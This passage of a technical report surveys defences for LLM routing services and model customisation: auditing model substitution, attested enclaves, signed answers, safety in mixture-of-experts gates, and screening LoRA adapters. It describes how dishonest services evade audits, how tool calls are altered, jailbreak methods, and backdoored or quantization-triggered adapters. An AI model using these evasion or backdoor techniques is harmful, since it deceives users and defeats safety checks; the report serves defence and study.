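Zhang, Zhang and Qin use a different clue. They ask for random digits or coin flips, because each model is biased in its own way when it tries to be random. Some answers are unusual for the genuine model but common for the substitute. If *a* is the share of such answers from the genuine model, *q* the share from the substitute and *f* the share from the service, then the estimated share of requests replaced is

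(*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

With *a* = 1%, *q* = 51% and *f* = 16%, the estimate is 15/50, or 30%. For pairs of models whose answers differed enough, the method detected a 30% replacement rate 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. The auditor needs to know the substitute model to make this estimate; otherwise, the method gives only a minimum replacement rate.

#### How a service can defeat the tests

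Random replacement makes detection harder because most of the sampled answers are genuine. If a service replaces 1% of its answers, an audit of 200 requests will contain two replaced answers on average, which is below the limit of 7 even if both stand out. Cai, Shi and colleagues list other ways to escape detection, including quantization, withholding information that auditors could use, and recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model. Requests for random digits are easy to recognise, but Mei and colleagues use ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which are harder to distinguish from customers' requests.

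A dishonest service could also train its cheap model to imitate the genuine model's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that other researchers have already done this. Even a well-designed audit covers only the period in which it runs, and a service can change models afterward.

Auditing a routing service also requires access to the genuine model. The audit in *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models. For a closed model such as Claude, the auditor has to buy comparison answers directly from the developer, but people often use a routing service because they cannot buy from the developer.

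### Attested hardware

Another approach is to prevent the service from reading or altering the text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) presents AEGIS, a routing service whose operator never handles plain text. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot see or change what happens inside.

The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which passes requests and answers on unchanged and holds the list of addresses to which it may send them. The operator's ordinary software still checks customers' accounts, chooses which provider account to use, stores the provider keys and calculates the bills. This software can select a provider from the list by name, but it cannot supply an address of its own. It receives the number of tokens each request used, but not their content.

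#### What the user checks before sending anything

An enclave protects users only if it runs the right program. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a measurement, a code that changes if anything in the program changes, and signs a statement containing it. A user of AEGIS, or a coding agent working for them, prepares once for each version of the program by reading the source code, building the program from it and confirming that its measurement matches the one the operator published in a public log.

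A small program on the user's computer then performs these steps at the start of each session:

1. It sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave returns a signed statement containing its measurement, the random number and a code identifying the certificate for the current connection.
3. The user's program confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that debugging is off and that all three values are correct.
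4. Only then does it send the request. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement, and the certificate prevents it from showing the user a genuine enclave's statement while directing the connection elsewhere. Checking the statement before the answer arrives also protects streamed answers. An agent may act on the start of an answer before the rest arrives, so a check on the complete answer could come too late.

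#### What the researchers tested

Xie and colleagues built a prototype of AEGIS on Amazon's cloud. They tried four types of attack from the study of 428 services: two that alter tool calls, one that alters them only under certain conditions, and one that copies secrets. All four worked on an ordinary routing service, and none worked on AEGIS. The traffic they recorded passing through the operator's part of the system was all encrypted. These tests confirm that the prototype follows its design, but the designers chose the attacks, and an outside team might find others.

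For a small request, the service added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same program without an enclave. Model calls took about a second, so users would not notice the delay. It grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one containing large images. All 300 test requests to three providers succeeded, as did 600 more in a test with many simultaneous requests.

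The part that handles plain text has only 851 lines of code, so a user can realistically inspect it. To test this, the researchers planted ten faults in separate copies of a small version. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. Because the test used only ten faults, Claude Code's true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. A malicious operator would also try to hide a fault better than the researchers did.

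#### What the guarantee leaves out

AEGIS protects text only between the user and the next company in the chain. The model provider still reads the text and could substitute another model. One of the three providers in the tests was OpenRouter, itself a routing service. The enclave guarantees that a request reaches OpenRouter unchanged but provides no guarantee about what happens after that.

The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can sometimes use this information to work out the length of each token in an answer and reconstruct part of the text. The operator can also refuse requests or cut off an answer, although it cannot make a cut-off answer look complete. The guarantee also assumes that the hardware is secure, and researchers have broken other enclaves.

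The design also excludes most of the routing discussed in this report, because AEGIS forwards each request to the model that the user named. A router that chooses a model by reading the request would have to run inside the enclave, which would add to the code that users have to inspect. The attestation would confirm which router was running, but users could still manipulate its choice with crafted inputs.

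### Answers signed by the model provider

Liu, Shou and colleagues propose that model providers sign their answers, much as mail servers sign emails so that the recipient can detect changes. The provider would use a secret key to sign the name of the model, the tool call and a random number from the user. The user's software would check the signature with the provider's public key before running the tool call. The check would fail if a service along the way had changed even one character. When the researchers published their paper in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that offered this.

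| | Signed answers | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to introduce it | Model provider | Routing service and user |
| Service reads prompts and secrets | Still possible | Prevented |
| Service alters a tool call | User can detect it | Prevented |
| Service alters the request | Not covered by the proposed fields | Prevented |
| Several services in a row | Covers the whole chain | Prototype covers only the first |
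| Provider uses a different model | Not covered | Not covered |

Signing is simpler for users, who do not have to inspect any code, and it works no matter how many services handle the answer. But it does not protect secrets in the request, because services can read the request before the provider signs the answer. A service could also add an instruction to the request and get a genuine signature on the harmful tool call that results. The provider could prevent this by also signing a hash of the request, which the user's software would check against the request it sent.

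A signature would also stop a routing service from passing off another company's model as Claude, for example, because only Anthropic could sign the answer. It helps less with open models, because the company that runs the model also signs its answers and could sign an answer from a cheaper model under the advertised name.

Both protections depend on somebody having a reason to adopt them. A provider that introduced signing would bear the cost, while much of the benefit would go to people who buy through intermediaries. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem and proposes introducing cryptographic protections in stages, each of which would immediately benefit those who adopt it. Its prototype works with LiteLLM.

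Preventing the company that runs a model from substituting another one requires attestation of the model itself. Xie and colleagues describe existing systems that let users verify the software serving a model before sending a prompt. Those systems work only for models their operators host, so users who choose one give up the free choice of provider that a routing service offers.

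## Routing among experts and adapters

A customer can verify which model is running without knowing which parts of it produced an answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gate selects sub-networks for each token. The company running the model may also add an adapter for a particular task, such as handling refunds. These choices can affect how safely the model behaves and are harder to test than a choice between separate models.

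### How a gate picks experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture of experts, some or all of these layers contain a set of experts and a gate. The token arrives as a list of numbers, *h*. The gate calculates a score *g*ᵢ for each expert, keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights with the softmax function:

*r*ᵢ = e^(*g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*g*ⱼ),

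where the sum covers only the experts it kept. Each of these experts processes the token, and the layer's output is the weighted sum Σᵢ *r*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*). The other experts do no work, so the model costs much less to run than its total size suggests.

Suppose three experts score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 for a token, and the gate keeps the top two. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 is about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The third expert contributes nothing, although it scored 0.1 less than the second. If its score rises to 1.05, it replaces the second expert and gets a weight of 0.28. If the experts' outputs are 10, 4 and −4 (real outputs are long lists of numbers), this 0.15 change in one score lowers the layer's output from 8.4 to 6.1.

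Real models can combine experts in far more ways. OLMoE, a small open model, selects 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, which allows about 4.4 billion different sets per layer. An expert also cannot answer a question by itself, so a developer cannot check each expert against a safety standard, as an operator could with separate models. The developer has to test the whole model, and the test requests may not use the same experts as real requests.

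### Whether safe behaviour lies in the gate or the experts

When a mixture-of-experts model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from experts that specialise in refusing, to which the gate sent the request, or from the experts that normally handle the subject. If safety depends mainly on the gate, anything that changes the route could remove the refusal. A refusal that depends on the experts should survive a change of route as long as the new experts have also learned to refuse.

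Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET* that, in three models, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful prompt shared an average of 7.2 to 7.9 of their eight main experts, compared with 5.3 to 6.7 for refusals of two different prompts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the gate in one model selected most experts equally often for harmful and harmless prompts. A few experts looked like "safety experts", but this pattern largely disappeared when the researchers counted every expert the gate had selected. Both results suggest that refusing doesn't usually require a separate set of experts.

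Attackers can also tie a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, to rarely used experts, which ordinary tests seldom reach.

### Safety training that changes the route

Safety training can increase the gate's role in refusals, even if that role is small at first. Developers often fine-tune all of a model's weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. Liang, Wang and colleagues argued in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (February 2026) that this can hide unsafe experts without correcting them. Training rewards any change that produces a refusal, including a change to the gate that sends harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The unsafe experts then change little, and a request with unfamiliar wording may still reach them.

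The researchers' alternative, RASA, starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim. The model refuses the plain version but answers a jailbreak version. For each expert, RASA calculates

Δ = share of jailbreak prompts that activate it − share of plain prompts that activate it.

An expert that is active for 40% of the jailbreak prompts and 15% of the plain ones has a Δ of 25 percentage points. RASA treats the experts with the highest values as safety-critical and alternates between two stages:

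1. It freezes the gate and trains only the safety-critical experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts. The gate cannot send these prompts elsewhere, so the training has to change the experts.
2. It freezes the experts and trains the gate to route the jailbreak prompts in much the same way as the plain ones.

The second stage is meant to keep jailbreak prompts away from unsafe experts that the first stage missed. It also limits over-refusal. Retraining experts changes the inputs to later gates, which can send harmless requests to experts that now refuse more often. In one test on OLMoE, leaving out the second stage raised over-refusal by 12 points.

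#### Restoring the original routes

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning relied on routing, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the retrained models to use the same experts. For each of three jailbreak methods, the table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged harmless.

| Jailbreak method | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
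|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

With the original routes, ordinary fine-tuning lost 51% to 73% of its improvement. It kept the rest, so it must have partly repaired the experts.

The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because RASA had barely changed the routes. Ordinary fine-tuning changed them five to nine times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, so restoring the original routes disturbed the ordinarily fine-tuned model more. That model's gate and experts had also adapted to each other, so using the original routes with the new experts might disrupt refusals even if the experts had improved. Jailbreak prompts still activated the safety-critical experts 82% to 85% as often as before, so ordinary fine-tuning had not simply bypassed them.

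Swapping experts between models gives better evidence that the repair lies in the experts. Putting the original weights back into a repaired model's safety-critical experts cut the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Moving the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

These experts may not be as specialised as the name suggests. In a separate analysis of OLMoE, RASA selected 234 to 265 of the model's 1,024 experts, all in the first six layers, where they made up about two thirds of the experts. If the random experts in the swapping test came from all 16 layers, part of the difference may reflect the importance of early layers in general. Drawing the random experts from the same layers would show whether it does.

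#### How far the repair extends

After training on all three jailbreak methods, OLMoE answered 98% to 100% of the test prompts harmlessly, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, did so for all of them. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics did not drop, but Qwen's over-refusal rate rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary fine-tuning led to higher over-refusal rates, between 50% and 97%.

Training on one jailbreak method gave uneven protection against the others. A version of Qwen trained only on Persuasion answered harmlessly 0% of the time against FlipAttack and 6% against DeepInception. When an attacker adapted over several turns, an extended version of RASA gave harmless answers in only 45% to 55% of cases, up from 20%. The largest model tested had 47 billion parameters, which is smaller than the largest commercial models.

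Developers can use the route-restoration test with any training method. If a retrained model refuses far less often when forced to use its old routes, its safety depends partly on the gate. The developer should then check that the model still refuses in every situation where routing might shift, such as in a new language, in a long conversation or after the model is compressed.

### What an adapter adds

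The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W*, which itself stays unchanged:

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. For an input *x*, the layer calculates *Wx* + *BAx*. Matrix *A* reduces the input's 4,096 numbers to 16, and *B* expands those into 4,096 corrections to the output.

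Adapters are small files that are easy to share, but they can have large effects because the correction applies to every token that passes through the layer. The effect also depends on the base model's weights *W*, so testing an adapter requires choosing a base model to run it on.

### How a system picks an adapter for each request

An operator can assign an adapter to each part of a product so that, for example, every request from the refunds page uses the refunds adapter. Automatic selection is useful when requests are mixed or there are many adapters. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRAuter, which matches a request to a task and then looks up the best adapters for that task.

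Before any requests arrive, the operator collects up to 200 graded examples of each task, such as translation or answering questions about a text. LoRAuter tests the available adapters on these examples, dropping the weaker ones in successive rounds, and records the best adapter for each task. It also represents each task by the average embedding of some of the task's examples.

When a request arrives, LoRAuter compares its embedding with those of the tasks, picks the closest three, and uses softmax to turn the similarities into weights. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each adapted layer calculates

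*Wx* + 0.5*B*₁*A*₁*x* + 0.3*B*₂*A*₂*x* + 0.2*B*₃*A*₃*x*.

Routing among adapters resembles a mixture-of-experts layer, except that strangers may have trained the adapters separately. LoRAuter selects adapters once per request, rather than once per token as a mixture-of-experts gate does.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) chooses adapters separately at each layer. It runs the request through every adapter and compares the direction of the resulting correction with that adapter's typical correction on its own training examples. The layer then uses the adapters with the closest match, so different layers may use different adapters for the same answer.

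#### Tests of usefulness

Dhasade and colleagues tested LoRAuter on 48 tasks with Llama 2 7B, an older open model. Their baseline always uses the adapter trained for the task. They call it an oracle, but a selection method can beat it because that adapter is not always the best choice for each question. LoRAuter achieved 101.2% of the baseline's score when the matching adapter was in the pool. When it was missing, LoRAuter achieved 88.4% using three adapters and 81.8% using one.

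LoRAuter still scored 85.7% when choosing from 1,567 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead of the original 48. It had no access to graded examples of the task being tested. It can therefore find useful adapters in a large, uneven collection whose training data nobody has inspected.

LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 points on the same model and set of tasks, compared with 58.2 for the adapter trained for each task. Without the matching adapter, it averaged 47.7. These are raw averages, so they are not directly comparable with LoRAuter's percentages.

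#### Missing tests of security

There seem to be no published tests of whether someone can manipulate this kind of selection or how often it picks a harmful adapter. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) uses "secure" in its title to refer to settings where training a router on private data would raise privacy concerns. Its method is guaranteed to find the adapter that responds most strongly to a request, but a strong response is not evidence that the adapter is safe.

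Combining adapters increases the chance of including a harmful one. If 1% of a pool is harmful, a request that uses three adapters chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% chance of using at least one harmful adapter. D Souza and colleagues' setup selects adapters at 64 points in the model. If each selection were an independent random choice of one adapter, the chance would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%. These figures are not forecasts, because real choices depend on the request and tend to agree with one another, but a method that chooses more often has more opportunities to select a harmful adapter.

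An operator could measure the risk by adding a harmless test adapter with an obvious effect, such as ending every answer with a fixed word, and counting how often the system selects it. The test should include requests on the adapter's subject, unrelated requests, and requests reworded to make the system select it.

### Checking adapters before they join the pool

Many public adapters fail much simpler checks. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked a random sample of 80 to see whether the base model named in each adapter's files exactly matched the intended one, and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a minimal amount. Only six (7.5%) passed. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 3% to 16%.

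One adapter for programming changed the weights so little that it had practically no effect. Another, offered for use with Llama 3.1, had been trained on Llama 3, so its large changes to the weights were meaningless on the newer model.

Adapters that pass checks individually can still work badly together. When Aharon and colleagues added four such adapters to Llama 3.1 8B at full strength, its score on school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on programming problems fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the mathematics score was almost unchanged at 70.5%, but the programming score was only 56.1%. Operators therefore also need to test the strength at which each adapter is added. The researchers add that their two checks cannot detect backdoors.

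#### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Testing an adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs will not reveal a backdoor, because the adapter behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a backdoor in the adapter's weights, without running the model. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the adapter's weight changes in a few directions, because it is a simple rule.

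One of the detector's measures is the share of an adapter's strength that lies in its main direction. If the strengths in three directions are 8, 1 and 1, the share is 80%, while strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give 40%. The detector calculates five such statistics for each of four weight matrices and combines the 20 numbers into a score.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families and tested each on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly. With only 50 clean adapters per detector, however, the true false-alarm rate could be about 6%, so if backdoors are rare, most alarms could be false. Training and testing used the same two kinds of trigger, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detectors would work on new kinds of backdoor.

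#### Looking for backdoors in behaviour

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares detecting backdoors from an adapter's weights with detecting them from its behaviour. The adapters classify prompts as ordinary or as attempts at prompt injection. The behavioural detector adds various phrases to test prompts and checks whether any of them cause the adapter to classify an unusual number of injections as ordinary.

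On the 1.5-billion-parameter model used for calibration, the behavioural detector separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly when the test phrases shared words with the trigger. When they did not, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. One of the detector's two measures failed completely on a backdoor with a different type of trigger.

A weight-based statistic also separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on that model, but it did not generalize to other models. On a related 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The behavioural detector worked with the same threshold on both this larger model and a small model from another family.

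These results are compatible with the perfect scores of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who trained a new detector for every family. Even when only the rank changed, a weight-based threshold that Lelle set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An operator with suitable calibration examples can use weights to screen a large collection quickly, but should also run the adapters that pass.

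#### Repairing a suspect adapter

Repairing a backdoored adapter is less reliable than rejecting it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests, with and without the adapter. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of request gives a "refusal direction", and backdoored adapters shifted it more than a clean one did. While the model writes an answer, the patch nudges it back towards its original refusal direction.

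The patch takes less than 20 seconds to prepare and lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by about one to two points. Across five kinds of backdoor, it reduced the average attack success rate from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model. With three other defences, the rate stayed at 72% or more. An operator who has another adapter would do better to discard the suspect one, because an adapter whose backdoor still works 40% of the time is hardly safe to deploy.

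### When compression changes the result

An adapter can pass a careful audit and still misbehave in the product because operators often compress the base model by rounding its weights (quantization). On a grid with steps of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.78 becomes 0.8. If *Q*(*W*) is the compressed matrix, an auditor who tests the full-precision model examines

*W* + *BA*,

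while users get answers from

*Q*(*W*) + *BA*.

The rounding errors from compressing a model usually do little harm. But Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (November 2026) that an adapter can behave normally on the full-precision model and make harmful decisions once the model is compressed. One content-moderation adapter wrongly approved 7% of a targeted group of unsafe requests before compression and 48% to 94% afterwards, depending on the compression method. Its weight statistics, including the weights' overall size, looked almost the same as those of the clean adapter.

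The researchers propose a paired audit. The operator runs each test input through the adapter twice, once with the full-precision base model and once with the exact compressed version it plans to use. For each group of inputs *c*, such as unsafe requests, it calculates

*H_c* = newly wrong decisions / inputs in the group,

where a newly wrong decision is one that was acceptable before compression and unacceptable after it. The operator rejects the combination if *H_c* exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. With 60 unsafe requests and a tolerance of 12.5%, eight newly wrong decisions would be enough.

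Separate rates show a failure in one group that an overall average could hide. The audit also counts new mistakes without subtracting the decisions that compression happens to correct.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on three tasks (moderation, judging the tone of financial text and choosing software functions) with five compression methods. The audit rejected the harmful adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and the clean ones in 0% to 4%. The trials varied the test inputs but used only one harmful adapter for each task, so they do not show how well the audit would detect other harmful adapters. The tolerance was 50% for two of the tasks, which would let a very unreliable adapter pass. Even at a tolerance of 12.5%, an adapter that failed completely on one subject would pass if that subject made up only a tenth of its group.

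Fine-tuning the harmful adapters on the compressed model, with up to 256 trusted examples per task, reduced the average rate of hijacked decisions from 75–99% to 0–6%. Fine-tuning had barely helped in the tests by Huo and colleagues, probably because the attack there used a hidden trigger phrase that clean training examples don't contain. Here, the affected inputs were an ordinary class of request that the trusted examples could cover.

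### Testing the combination that users get

The operator needs to test the base model at the precision used in deployment, with the chosen adapters at their actual strengths and the real selection method running. For a mixture of experts, this test also covers any change in the gate's choices. Compression slightly alters the gate's inputs, which could reverse the ranking of two experts with nearly equal scores.

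The number of adapter combinations quickly becomes too large to test. A pool of 48 adapters contains 17,296 different sets of three, and a pool of 1,567 contains about 640 million, even before counting the different strengths at which adapters can be applied. An operator can keep the pool small and assign a single tested adapter to sensitive work such as moderation or payments. For other work, it can log which combinations occur in a sample of real requests, test the most common ones, and send requests that would need an untested combination to the base model alone.

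The log should record the version of the base model, the compression settings, and each adapter's version and strength. As with a router, a change to any of these or to the selection method requires new tests.
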